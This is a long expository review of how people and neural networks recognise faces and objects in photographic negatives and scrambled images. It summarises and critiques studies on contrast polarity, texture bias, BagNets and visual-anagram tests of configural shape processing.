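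In brain scans of eight people, a face-selective region called the fusiform face area responded about as strongly to chimeras as to ordinary faces, and less strongly to full negatives. The explanation also fits the earlier finding that people are better at matching faces lit from below when the images are in negative. Such lighting can make the eye region brighter than its surroundings, and negation makes it darker again, as it usually is.

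The test is less severe than it appears because Gilad and colleagues adjusted the whole picture before making each chimera so that the skin was mid-grey, which helped them blend the eyes into the negative. Mid-grey is 0.5, and negation leaves it at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The skin in the chimeras therefore kept roughly its original average tone, while the hair, mouth and shading changed. An eye region at 0.2 also remained darker than the surrounding skin, as the test required. If the skin had been pale, at 0.8, its negative would have been 0.2, and the restored eyes would not have stood out.

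Sormaz, Andrews and Young (2013), in *Contrast Negation and the Importance of the Eye Region for Holistic Representations*, repeated the test with plain rectangles and no blending. Five groups of eight people tried to name 32 celebrities, and their scores were again relative to the faces they knew.

| Region restored | Recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Forehead | 50.6% |
| Nose | 49.0% |
| Mouth | 56.6% |
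| Eyes | 75.7% |

Only the eyes gave a significant improvement. In a second experiment, covering the negative eyes with grey did not help (34.9%, versus 47.8% for the full negative), so the improvement did not come simply from removing misleading eyes.

A further experiment tested whether any pair of eyes with normal polarity would help. People recognised 45.5% of full negatives and 81.0% of negatives with eyes restored from the same photograph. Eyes from a different photograph of the same person worked nearly as well (71.7%), but another celebrity's eyes gave only 39.9%, even though Sormaz and colleagues accepted either person's name as correct. Restoring the usual order of light and dark was evidently not enough. It may still have helped, since misleading identity information from the other person's eyes could have cancelled the benefit. Eyes averaged over many people would make a better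 test, because they would restore the order without suggesting a particular wrong person.

### Why negation is not a second form of scrambling

Negatives keep the arrangement of the face, so people might still combine the parts into a whole. Hole, George and Dunsmore (1999) tested this in *Evidence for holistic processing of faces viewed as photographic negatives*, using composite faces shown upright or inverted and in positive or negative. The bottom halves interfered to a similar degree in positives and negatives. They still interfered in a second experiment, where different views of the same person prevented people from simply matching details of the pictures.

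*The role of holistic processing (2011)* cites this result as evidence that a person can process a face holistically and still have trouble telling it from others. Hole and colleagues suggest that the composite effect may reflect an early stage that binds the parts together, before more exact processing of spatial relations. Their result therefore does not show that people perceive the distances between parts normally in a negative. Russell's shape set provides some evidence that they do, because its faces differed in spacing, among other things, and negation did not significantly reduce accuracy. In a 1990 experiment by Kemp and colleagues, however, people were less sensitive to displaced features in negatives. Russell notes that this experiment used pure black-and-white pictures of a single face, which may have exaggerated the effect of negation.

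Sormaz and colleagues found further evidence that people combine the parts of a largely negative face. Recognition fell from 71.5% to 52.9% when they placed the restored eyes beside the face instead of in their normal position. The same parts were visible in both cases, so the benefit of restoring the eyes depended on a face-like arrangement.

Liu and Chaudhuri (1998) see a larger change in how people process negatives. In *Are there qualitative differences between face processing in photographic positive and negative?*, they conclude from five experiments that the difference is one of kind rather than degree. According to Dumont, Roux-Sibilon and Goffaux (2024), in *Horizontal face information is the main gateway*, some recent studies found that negation had little or no effect on holistic processing, while others found that it could be disruptive. The composite results are good evidence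 that negation doesn't abolish holistic processing, but not that it leaves every part of that processing intact.

Negation also differs from inversion. The eye region is a dark band between a lighter forehead and lighter cheeks. Turning the picture upside down puts the band below the cheeks and above the forehead, but it stays dark. Negation makes it light without moving it. In Bruce and Langton's celebrity experiment, inversion lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 70.4%, and combining inversion with negation lowered it to 25.1%. If the two alterations disrupted exactly the same information, adding negation to inversion should have lowered accuracy less.

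Bruce and Langton took the roughly additive losses as a sign that the two alterations affect different processes, but this inference is not secure. If each alteration independently removed its own proportion of correct answers, the combination should have left about 41% correct (0.554 × 0.704 / 0.946), well above the actual result. The five-second limit complicates this calculation, because people may have failed simply by running out of time.

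Dumont and colleagues tested whether inversion and negation disrupt different information in a face. They filtered photographs of actors to keep only structure running in one direction, such as horizontal bands, and asked 21 people to match the actors' identities. Both inversion and negation impaired matching most when the pictures contained horizontal structure. This structure includes the eyebrows, eyes and mouth, and therefore much of the alternation between light and dark from forehead to chin. The two alterations may affect the same bands in different ways, inversion by changing their position and negation by swapping light and dark.

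### Why objects suffer less

Vuong and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Subramaniam and Biederman in which people judged whether two pictures showed the same face or the same chair. When one picture was a positive and the other a negative, people did worse with faces but not with chairs. Nederhouser, Mangini and Biederman note in *Recognition of non face objects, designed to require the same stimulus processing* that this difference remained when the faces and chairs in mismatched pairs were equally dissimilar, according to a measure based on image filters. This suggests that the difference does not arise simply because faces resemble each other more than chairs do.

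Negation can also make objects harder to match. Opposite polarity lowered accuracy on matching pairs of pigmented Greebles by 11 percentage points, half the loss for pigmented faces. Vuong and colleagues found a significant loss of d′ for pigmented but not for uniform Greebles, and took this as evidence that pigmentation matters for objects too. Their average accuracy figures support this less strongly. When calculated from those averages, d′ drops by about 0.35 for both kinds of Greeble, because people also became better at rejecting non-matching pairs of pigmented Greebles when the polarity differed. The evidence that negation affects faces more than Greebles is stronger than the evidence that pigmentation caused the Greeble effect.

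Gilad and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how consistent the polarity is within a category. The windows of a car may be lighter or darker than its body, so a useful description of cars would record that a contrast exists there without specifying its direction. In terms of the two filters, this description would use p + q, which is the same in a negative. In faces, the eyes are almost always darker than the surrounding skin, so there is no such reason to ignore the direction.

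This regularity seems to help people detect faces as well as identify them. Liu-Shuang and colleagues showed volunteers 12 pictures a second, with a face as every eighth picture, and recorded their brain activity. A response that repeated at the rate of the faces showed that the brain was distinguishing them from the other pictures. This response appeared at 5.1% of full contrast with ordinary pictures, and at about twice that contrast in a separate group who saw negatives.

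If people learn this regularity from experience, learning to tell similar objects apart might increase the effect of negation on recognizing them. The evidence is mixed. Vuong and colleagues cite one study in which people with extensive training on Greebles named negative ones more slowly than beginners did. They also cite an experiment with smooth, blob-like objects in which practice did not increase the effect, but they question whether the volunteers had become experts, because the criterion was the number of trials completed rather than the level of skill reached.

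## How networks respond to negative images

Face-trained networks also do worse with negatives, and in the closest comparison with people they did much worse. In *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) showed the faces of ten celebrities to volunteers and to two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG19, both trained on FaceScrub, photographs of several hundred celebrities. The faces came in four versions: blurred grey pictures, negatives of these, "two-tone" pictures in pure black and white, and negatives of those.

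| Faces | People correct | Networks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred negative | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone negative | 53.1% | 18.0% |

The networks did as well as people on blurred faces. Negation then cost people 27.3 percentage points and the networks 72.5.

### Two-tone faces

Psychologists call two-tone pictures Mooney images, after Craig Mooney, who introduced them to the field. To make one, a researcher blurs a greyscale photograph, then turns every pixel above a chosen brightness white and every other pixel black (Milne, Lisi and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*).

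Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A forehead at 0.7 becomes white and an eye region at 0.3 becomes black. A cheek that is 0.6 on its lit side and 0.4 on its shaded side splits in two, and the shaded half merges with the eye above it. The picture loses the real boundary between eye and cheek and gains a sharp edge where there was only a shadow. According to the paper on *MooneyMaker*, a program that produces these two-tone images, they are hard to recognise because viewers can't tell which edges belong to the object and which come from the lighting. Two-tone images also lose all texture.

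Two-tone images do not reverse contrast polarity. If one region of the blurred photograph is lighter than another, either the lighter region becomes white and the darker one black, or both become the same shade. The size of the contrast is lost, whereas a negative preserves it and reverses the direction. The networks did better with the two-tone faces, which suggests that they rely more on the direction of a contrast than on its size. People also did better with the two-tone faces, but by a smaller margin. These results might not hold for every set of pictures, because a different threshold or a stronger blur would change how much a two-tone face loses.

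Zhao and colleagues conclude that reversing polarity harms networks disproportionately. The grey faces support this well, but the two-tone faces support it less clearly. Negating the two-tone faces lowered accuracy by 23.1 points for people and 19.5 points for the networks. The networks were less accurate to begin with, however, so they lost a larger share of their correct answers, about half compared with 30% for people.

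Part of the networks' trouble may be with two-tone images in general. Milne and colleagues showed two-tone pictures, mostly of objects and animals, to three networks trained to recognise objects. AlexNet named none of them correctly, while NASNet-Large, a much deeper network, did about as well as children aged four and five. The networks were no better at recognising two-tone versions of photographs from their own training set than versions of new photographs. By contrast, in a pilot group of nine adults, accuracy on the new two-tone pictures rose from 61% to 94% after they had seen the original photographs.

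A face-trained network can at least detect many two-tone faces. In *Mooney Face Image Processing in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Compared to Humans*, Zeman, Leers and Op de Beeck (2022) tested whether a network called DeepFace could tell if such pictures showed a face. With its false-alarm rate set to match people's, the network accepted 62.7% of upright two-tone faces and 42.3% of upside-down ones, while people accepted 85.7% and 57.3%. Pictures that were difficult for the network also tended slightly to be difficult for the volunteers. The study tested only detection and included no negatives, so it does not explain why the networks in the celebrity experiment misidentified people.

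### What else could explain the gap

Zhao and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people and networks process faces in fundamentally different ways. Some of the gap may come from the test. The study is a conference abstract and does not report the number of volunteers or separate scores for the two networks.

The paper also does not give the number of names the networks chose among. If each network had an output for everyone in FaceScrub, it could mistake a negative face for any of several hundred other people. Volunteers who knew which ten celebrities to expect would have had a much easier task. The longer list would hardly matter for blurred faces, which the networks recognised easily, but it could considerably lower their scores on the harder pictures. If the networks also chose among only ten names, guessing would have scored 10%, so their 18.0% on two-tone negatives would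 be close to chance.

Both network designs are more than ten years old, and the researchers did not test sharp negatives. Blurring removes fine detail, such as individual eyebrow hairs, that might have raised or lowered the networks' accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two older CNNs handle blurred negative faces badly, but it does not reliably measure how far face-trained networks in general fall short of people.

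### Digits, traffic signs and objects

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, had already found large drops in accuracy on pictures other than faces. They trained small CNNs only on ordinary positive images from three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle).

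| Pictures | Viewer | Ordinary | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Network | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| Digits | Network also trained on shifted and mirrored digits | 99.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | Shallowest network | 78.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | Deepest network | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Traffic signs, colour | Network | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Traffic signs, grey | Network | 98.1% | 12.3% |
| Traffic signs, colour | People | 98.5% | 97.3% |
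| Traffic signs, grey | People | 98.0% | 96.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time for digits and objects and about 4% for signs, so the networks scored only slightly above chance on negative images of signs.

Ten people took the traffic sign test without knowing that some of the pictures would be negatives, but they had an example of every sign for comparison. Hosseini and colleagues point out that a person who notices the wrong colours can use shape instead; for example, only one kind of sign in the set is an octagon. This makes the test much easier than naming a celebrity from memory.

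Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how varied the training images are. CIFAR-10 includes birds of many colours, so a network has to learn to recognise birds without relying on a particular colour. Signs of one kind look much alike, so the network never has to learn that their tones can vary. The grey signs gave almost the same result as the coloured ones, so wrong hues alone do not explain the drop in accuracy.

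This account fits the order of the results, but the collections differ in other ways. The digits are thin white strokes on black, so their negatives are almost entirely white, and a network may fail on them because of the large change in average brightness as well as the reversed edges. A better test would vary only the diversity, for instance by training one network on signs in their usual tones and another on the same signs in many tones.

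Variety in the training pictures does not always help. Adding shifted and mirrored digits hardly changed accuracy on ordinary digits, but it cut accuracy on negatives from 34.7% to 12.4%, and the drop appeared each time Hosseini and colleagues repeated the experiment. Every added digit was still white on black, so the extra variety may have taught the network to look for white strokes anywhere in the picture, which would make it depend on polarity even more. They did not test this explanation, but their result suggests that variety has to include changes in tone to help with negatives.

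Deeper networks did better on both ordinary and negative CIFAR-10 pictures. On negatives, the deepest network kept 57% of its ordinary accuracy, and the shallowest kept 49%. As training went on, the networks tended to get worse at recognising negatives, though they remained accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Training on negatives

Hosseini and colleagues also trained networks on negative digits and signs. Some networks first learned the ordinary pictures and then continued training on negatives alone, which made them better with negatives but worse with ordinary pictures. Other networks trained on negatives from the start. The more negatives they had, the better they did with both kinds of picture, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed low.

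A network therefore does best with whichever polarity it has trained on, and negatives are not harder in themselves. Similarly, the networks that Dobs and colleagues trained on upside-down faces did better with upside-down faces. When only a few negatives were available, networks that had started with ordinary pictures did better on negatives than those that had not. Evidently some of what they had learned carried over, perhaps the shapes of the digits and signs.

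Neither experiment trained a network on positives and negatives together, which is the obvious way to make it accurate on both. Hosseini and colleagues accept that training on any particular alteration can make a network good at handling it, but they object that no training set can include every alteration a system might encounter. Training on negatives would also make them less useful for comparing networks with people, who recognised about 70% of the negative celebrities and presumably had little practice with negatives.

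### Newer networks

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran a large test of negatives, using general pictures instead of faces. They altered the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions and gave them to nine vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models came from four families with publicly available weights. One question set, MMBench, mostly tests whether a model can tell what is in a picture. The other, MMMU-Pro, has harder questions on academic and professional subjects.

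| Alteration | Points lost on MMBench | Points lost on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Flipped top to bottom | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour removed | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The models answered an average of about 88% of MMBench questions correctly from the original pictures and about 78% from negatives. The older CNNs lost much more accuracy, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A vision-language model can often choose a sensible answer from the wording of the question alone, and these models would have scored about 41% on MMBench without any pictures.

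Negating the images lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues suggest that perception tasks depend on absolute colour relationships, while reasoning does not. But the MMMU-Pro questions also depend much less on the pictures. Providing the picture raised accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Negation therefore removed about 22% of the benefit of having a picture on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro, a much smaller relative difference than the one between 10.1 and 1.4 points.

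Models may have lost some points on MMBench for describing negatives correctly. The benchmark kept the original answers, so a model that named the new colour of a shirt would be marked wrong. Removing or swapping colours causes the same problem, but each lowered scores by only 3.2 points. The larger drop from negatives is therefore probably due partly to the reversal of light and dark.

The result also complicates the paper's main conclusion, that these models are most fragile when an alteration disturbs a picture's spatial structure. Saxena and colleagues suspect this fragility comes from the way vision transformers divide images into patches. Strongly darkening the pictures lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points, which fits their view. But turning the pictures into negatives, which leaves every edge in place, lowered scores almost as much as flipping them.

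Reversing part of a picture can be just as harmful. Solarising, which reverses only the pixels brighter than a chosen level, lowered MMBench scores by an average of 5.6 points at its mildest setting. At the strongest setting, the average loss per family ranged from 8.5 to 12.9 points.

Tests of current face recognition networks seem to have left out negatives. *OODFace* (2024) compares eight networks, including ArcFace and TransFace, on faces with many kinds of damage. Its lighting, weather and sensor alterations include changes to brightness, contrast and colour, but none that swaps light and dark. In one of its test sets, all eight networks scored 100% on the undamaged faces and still scored 100% after the brightness or colour changes. Altering the contrast lowered ArcFace's score to 88.8% and TransFace's to 98.9%. High scores after such changes are weak evidence of how a network handles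 negatives, because it can tolerate a brighter or redder face while still relying on the eyes being darker than the skin.

### Why people and networks may fail for different reasons

People lose a lot of accuracy on negative faces but almost none on negative traffic signs, while the networks lost most of their accuracy on both. This suggests that people can usually cope with reversed tones but have particular trouble with faces, while the networks had general trouble with pictures unlike those they were trained on. The comparison is rough because the faces and signs came from different studies, with different networks, and the signs were easy for people. A firmer test would train networks of one design on individual faces, individual birds and kinds of object, as Yovel and colleagues did for inversion, and compare how much accuracy each loses on negatives.

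People also have trouble at an earlier step, recognizing that a negative shows a face at all. In the experiment with rapid streams of pictures, Liu-Shuang and colleagues found that the brain's response to ordinary faces reached full strength at 22.6% of normal contrast, while the response to negatives needed 69%. A network that can answer only with a person's name doesn't have this step, so it outputs a name for any picture.

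Networks and people may also rely on different cues. If misleading shading is part of the human difficulty, a network that makes little use of a face's shape would not share that difficulty. Jeon and colleagues also gave networks their task of telling a textureless human face from a macaque one. VGG-Face, which scored 98.95% on face photographs, scored 57% on this task, compared with 91% for people and 50% for guessing. The pictures included negatives, but the researchers do not report the networks' scores on them separately.

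Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, found a similar weakness even in networks given extra training on face photographs. These networks had almost no success with faces defined by geometry alone, but networks trained only on textureless faces readily recognised textured ones.

Photograph-trained networks may therefore fail on negatives mainly because the tones of hair, skin and eyes are reversed, rather than because they misread the shape of the face. The evidence is indirect. A network might use shape in an ordinary photograph, where texture helps it locate the parts, and still fail when the texture is missing. Testing the networks that learned from textureless faces with negatives would help settle this. If reversed tones are the main problem, those networks should lose less accuracy than networks trained on photographs.

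Even a network that relies on contrast polarity may not use the contrasts that matter to people. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, trained an AlexNet to identify people and showed it cartoon faces made of 11 flat patches, such as the forehead, nose and left eye. They varied the brightness of the patches at random, then checked, for each of the 55 pairs of patches, which units responded more when one particular patch was lighter. In every layer they reported, most preferences involved the forehead, the largest patch. In monkeys, most neurons in one face-selective area prefer contrasts involving the eyes or nose, and for a given pair they mostly respond more when the same patch is lighter. The network's preferences matched the neurons' no better than chance.

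People recognised negatives much better in experiments that restored the eye region to normal. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a face-trained network. If the forehead matters most to the network, restoring the eyes might improve its recognition only a little, and restoring the forehead might improve it more. In people, Sormaz et al. found no significant benefit from restoring the forehead.

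A test on networks would need to restore regions of equal area, because restoring the forehead changes more of the input than restoring the eyes. It would also need an ordinary face with one region made negative, because any partly restored picture contains unnatural borders between positive and negative. The losses from solarising suggest that mixing polarities can itself cause errors. If restoring the eyes still helped more than restoring an equal area of forehead or cheek, the network would depend on the same region of the face as people do.

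## Recognition from local features alone

A network could recognise most things without using the arrangement of a picture's parts, provided that small details carry enough information. The strongest version of the claim is that image classifiers ordinarily work this way, adding up separate evidence from each small region regardless of how the regions fit together. Researchers have debated this mostly using networks trained to recognise objects.

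### Networks that only add up patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed that local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet. They took ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and replaced many of its three-by-three filters with filters one pixel wide, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square of the picture. The resulting network, a BagNet, classifies a picture as a sum of patches by scoring every square separately for each of 1,000 categories and averaging the scores.

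Using squares 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the area of a 224-pixel picture, the BagNet ranked the correct category among its top five answers for 87.6% of pictures. With 17-pixel squares it did so for 80.5%, matching AlexNet, which can combine information from the whole picture. The squares that provide evidence for the tench, a large fish, often show fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up like a trophy. The evidence for a bridegroom comes mainly from where the suit meets the neck.

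BagNets show that a network can classify ImageNet pictures without using the arrangement of their parts, but not that ordinary networks do, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of the same strategy in ordinary networks. They scrambled pictures with a texture-synthesis program that roughly preserves the statistics of VGG-16's internal features. People found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The program does not work properly for newer designs such as ResNet, so this result covers only one family of networks.

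Another test uses the fact that parts do not interact in a sum. A BagNet would find more evidence for "bicycle" in five loose wheels than in a photograph of a complete bicycle. Let ℓ(x) be the evidence for a category in picture x, let xᵢ be the picture with patch i masked, and let x_all be the picture with all the chosen patches masked. If the patches contribute separately, then

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_all) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(xᵢ)]

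Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each picture in separate squares and measured how well the two sides of this equation correlated. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction, and masking small patches harmed them less. Brendel and Bethge took this smaller harm as a sign that these networks use larger spatial relationships. So even in 2019, the strongest form of the claim fitted VGG-16 better than its successors.

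### Texture or local shape

In the same year, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment that made "texture bias" a standard description of CNNs. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures like the cat with elephant skin mentioned earlier. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the test, which has 1,280 pictures in 16 categories and this score:

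shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of pictures the network labels by shape, and n_t is the number it labels by texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025), people typically choose the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70% to 80% of trials.

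Burgert and colleagues recently disputed what this shows. They point out that the "texture" in these pictures includes colour and pieces of outline, and that it fills the background as well as the object, which gives the network more evidence of texture than of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards choosing by shape.

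Kim and colleagues found that people often could not tell what the textures were. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, volunteers' answers agreed at 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. The researchers made new pictures that each show a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct label among all their answers, with first place counting as 1, second as 1/2 and so on. By this measure, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original test. However, the new pictures test what a network can recognise when a cue is clear, in categories that the researchers chose because either shape or texture identifies them well, and not which cue the network uses in an ordinary photograph that contains both.

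Burgert and colleagues tested that more directly by removing one cue at a time from photographs. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps strong edges, and disrupted shape by shuffling square blocks of each image. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
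| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. This contradicts the claim that CNNs are biased towards texture, but not the broader claim that they rely on local evidence, because an ear's outline is also a local feature. When images were divided into a three-by-three grid and the blocks, each about 75 pixels wide, were shuffled, even the basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy. People did too, so a network's success with coarsely shuffled objects doesn't show that it uses a strategy people don't.

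The 28% is also hard to interpret, because 37-pixel blocks cut through parts and add many edges. Modern training more than doubled the figure without changing the design. The researchers acknowledge that the increase may be partly due to training on altered pictures that resemble shuffled ones.

### Silhouettes with one half reversed

Nicholas Baker and James Elder (2022) removed texture altogether by using silhouettes of objects. They cut each silhouette in two along a horizontal line, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. The researchers called the results "Frankensteins", and Elder described them in York University's *Research: Even smartest AI models don’t match human visual processing* (2022) as having "all the right local features, but in the wrong places". The altered silhouettes confused people but not the networks. Making the networks' training or design more like the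 brain did not lead them to use configuration, and none of them could predict people's judgments trial by trial.

The result supports an earlier conclusion in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), that networks encode short pieces of edge and the relations between them but "do not appear to represent global shape at all". Silhouettes have no texture, so the networks must have been using some kind of shape. Doshi and colleagues point out that the method is limited because flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing, and plain black silhouettes can hide subtle changes in configuration. Each half also keeps the arrangement of its own parts, so a network that recognises a bear from the layout of its head and shoulders could still recognise the altered silhouette, even though it is using arrangement over a fairly large area.

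### Scrambling inside the network

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, replied to the claim by leaving the picture intact and scrambling the network's internal features. They trained a base network whose units each respond to a limited area, from 11 to 227 pixels wide. They then froze its weights and removed its classification step, which left a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers describing one area of the picture. A follow-up network learned to classify the picture from this grid by combining neighbouring positions over several layers. The researchers scrambled the features by moving the lists to different positions in the grid.

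The base network processes an ordinary picture, so this method doesn't cut through a wheel or an eye or add artificial edges, as shuffling the picture would. Each list still describes a real piece of the picture, and only its position changes. However, the follow-up network receives unusual combinations of neighbours, so the researchers also tried swapping lists only between nearby positions. Accuracy fell much less, which suggests that the loss from full scrambling comes mainly from disrupting the large-scale arrangement. The control isn't perfect, because swapping nearby lists, which often describe similar or overlapping areas, is also a milder change.

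On 125 kinds of hand-drawn sketch, which have outlines but no surface texture, adding a follow-up network greatly improved base networks with small areas, and scrambling the features at test time severely reduced accuracy. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the follow-up network helped little and scrambling did little harm. Results on ImageNet fell in between. A follow-up network that could not combine features from different positions gave only a slight improvement, so the benefit for sketches did not come simply from extra layers.

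Farahat and colleagues also trained follow-up networks on features in one fixed scrambled order. These networks could adapt to the new order during training, but they improved less on sketches than networks with the normal order, and did not improve at all on photographs. Their filters combine only neighbouring positions, so the networks could not easily put together parts that the scrambling had moved far apart.

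Scrambling affected some ImageNet categories much more than others. With a base network limited to 11 pixels, the worst-affected category kept only 5% of its score and the least affected kept 91%. Zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected. Water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were affected most. For the animal photographs, the range was only 61% to 96%, but they cover 50 categories rather than 1,000, so fewer extremes are to be expected.

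CNNs can therefore learn to use arrangement when local detail is not enough, and they do. But Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that the networks capture the shape of a whole object. Even for sketches, enlarging the base network's areas beyond 47 pixels, about 4% of the picture, brought little improvement. The networks seem to assemble small details into medium-sized features, such as a horse's head, and then collect those as local evidence.

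### Two animals from the same sixteen patches

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that a classifier cannot pass using local evidence alone. They used visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square patches in different orders. One order might show a wolf and the other an elephant. To make such a pair, they started an image generator from random noise. At each step, the generator estimated how to make the picture more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. The program then put the second estimate back into the original order and combined it with the first, so that the same patches formed both animals.

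The main test has 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

Guessing among nine animals would succeed on one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored arrangement completely would give both pictures the same answer, so it would score zero.

The researchers tested 86 trained networks, including these:

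| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | Category labels | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | Category labels | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Category labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 transformer | Category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 transformer | Pictures and captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
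| DINOv2-B/14 transformer | Pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The BagNets are an important control for clues at the borders between patches. Rearranging the patches changes what meets at these borders, and a network might identify an animal from that without using the overall arrangement. A BagNet's squares straddle the borders, yet all three BagNets scored close to chance, which rules out clues up to 33 pixels wide. The patches are 64 pixels wide, so a network could still succeed by relating neighboring patches, which uses their arrangement but not that of the whole animal.

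The supervised transformer and SigLIP are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP scores more than three times as high on the anagrams (77.8% against 23.6%). Requiring correct answers on both pictures of a pair exaggerates the gap. If success on one picture were independent of success on the other, SigLIP would name about 88% of single pictures correctly and the supervised transformer about 49%, which is still a large difference. The highest-scoring networks came close to people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

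Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training that rewards agreement between small crops and the whole picture. DINOv2 learns to match its output for a small crop to its output for a larger one, and SigLIP learns to match a picture to a caption that describes all of it. But SigLIP and the supervised transformer also learned from different pictures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of captions. Scores also depend on how a transformer encodes position. The supervised transformer in the table encodes each patch's absolute position, while versions that encode the positions of patches relative to one another scored between 39% and 53%.

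A network might also score badly because it is unfamiliar with pictures like these, which look like paintings in black paint. The researchers reply that even low-scoring networks can recognise single pictures from the set. They also compared the pictures' embeddings. In ResNet-50 (which scored 16.7%), a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches had more similar embeddings than two wolves made from different patches, even in the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another caption-trained network (which scored 77.8%), the two wolves were more similar by the later layers. Low scores are therefore at least partly due to embeddings that group pictures by their patches rather than by the animal shown. The ranking of networks barely changed when the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs (a correlation of 0.99).

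### Why shape bias is a different measure

Across the 86 networks, shape bias correlated with the anagram score at 0.64 but accounted for only 41% of its variation. Three methods increased shape bias considerably but hardly affected the anagram score: training on pictures with misleading textures, training on pictures altered to fool the network, and silencing all but the most active units in each layer.

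Shape bias is the proportion of a network's shape and texture answers that match the shape, so it can rise because the network has become worse at recognising texture. Suppose a network labels 1,000 pictures whose shape and texture conflict, and gives 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. If further training reduces the texture answers to 100 and leaves the shape answers at 200, its shape bias rises to 67%, although it recognises shapes no better.

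Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version that also takes account of N, the total number of pictures:

corrected bias = √(n_s / (n_s + n_t)) × √(n_s / N)

The correction reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the same example, corrected bias still rises from 0.22 to 0.37. Removing the misleading texture from the background also raised the scores of a wide range of networks, without any change to the networks.

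The other reason is that the conflicting pictures never rearrange an object's parts. A network could get full credit for recognizing a cat by shape when it had detected only the outline of one pointed ear. When Doshi and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on misleading textures, the regions that contributed most to its answers were often still small fragments rather than the whole object.

### Attention between distant patches

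In a standard transformer, patches affect one another only through self-attention, so blocking some of these connections shows which ones the network depends on. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. They restricted one block of layers at a time, letting each patch receive information either only from patches one or two steps away or only from patches farther away. They did not restrict the "class token", a separate list of numbers that summarises the picture for the final answer.

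Restricting each patch's attention to nearby patches changed the class token substantially and lowered the anagram score, especially in the middle layers. Restricting attention to distant patches made almost no difference. The same restrictions had less effect on the low-scoring supervised transformer. The researchers conclude that early layers process patches locally, middle layers reinterpret each patch using distant ones, and late layers collect the results.

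The first restriction removes far more connections than the second. It leaves each patch with at most 13 of the 256 patches, counting itself and those within two steps, where each step goes up, down or sideways. The second leaves at least 243. Some of the damage from the first restriction may therefore come from removing 95% of the connections rather than from removing the long ones in particular, though the smaller effect on the supervised transformer suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. A fairer comparison would let each patch receive information from 12 random distant patches.

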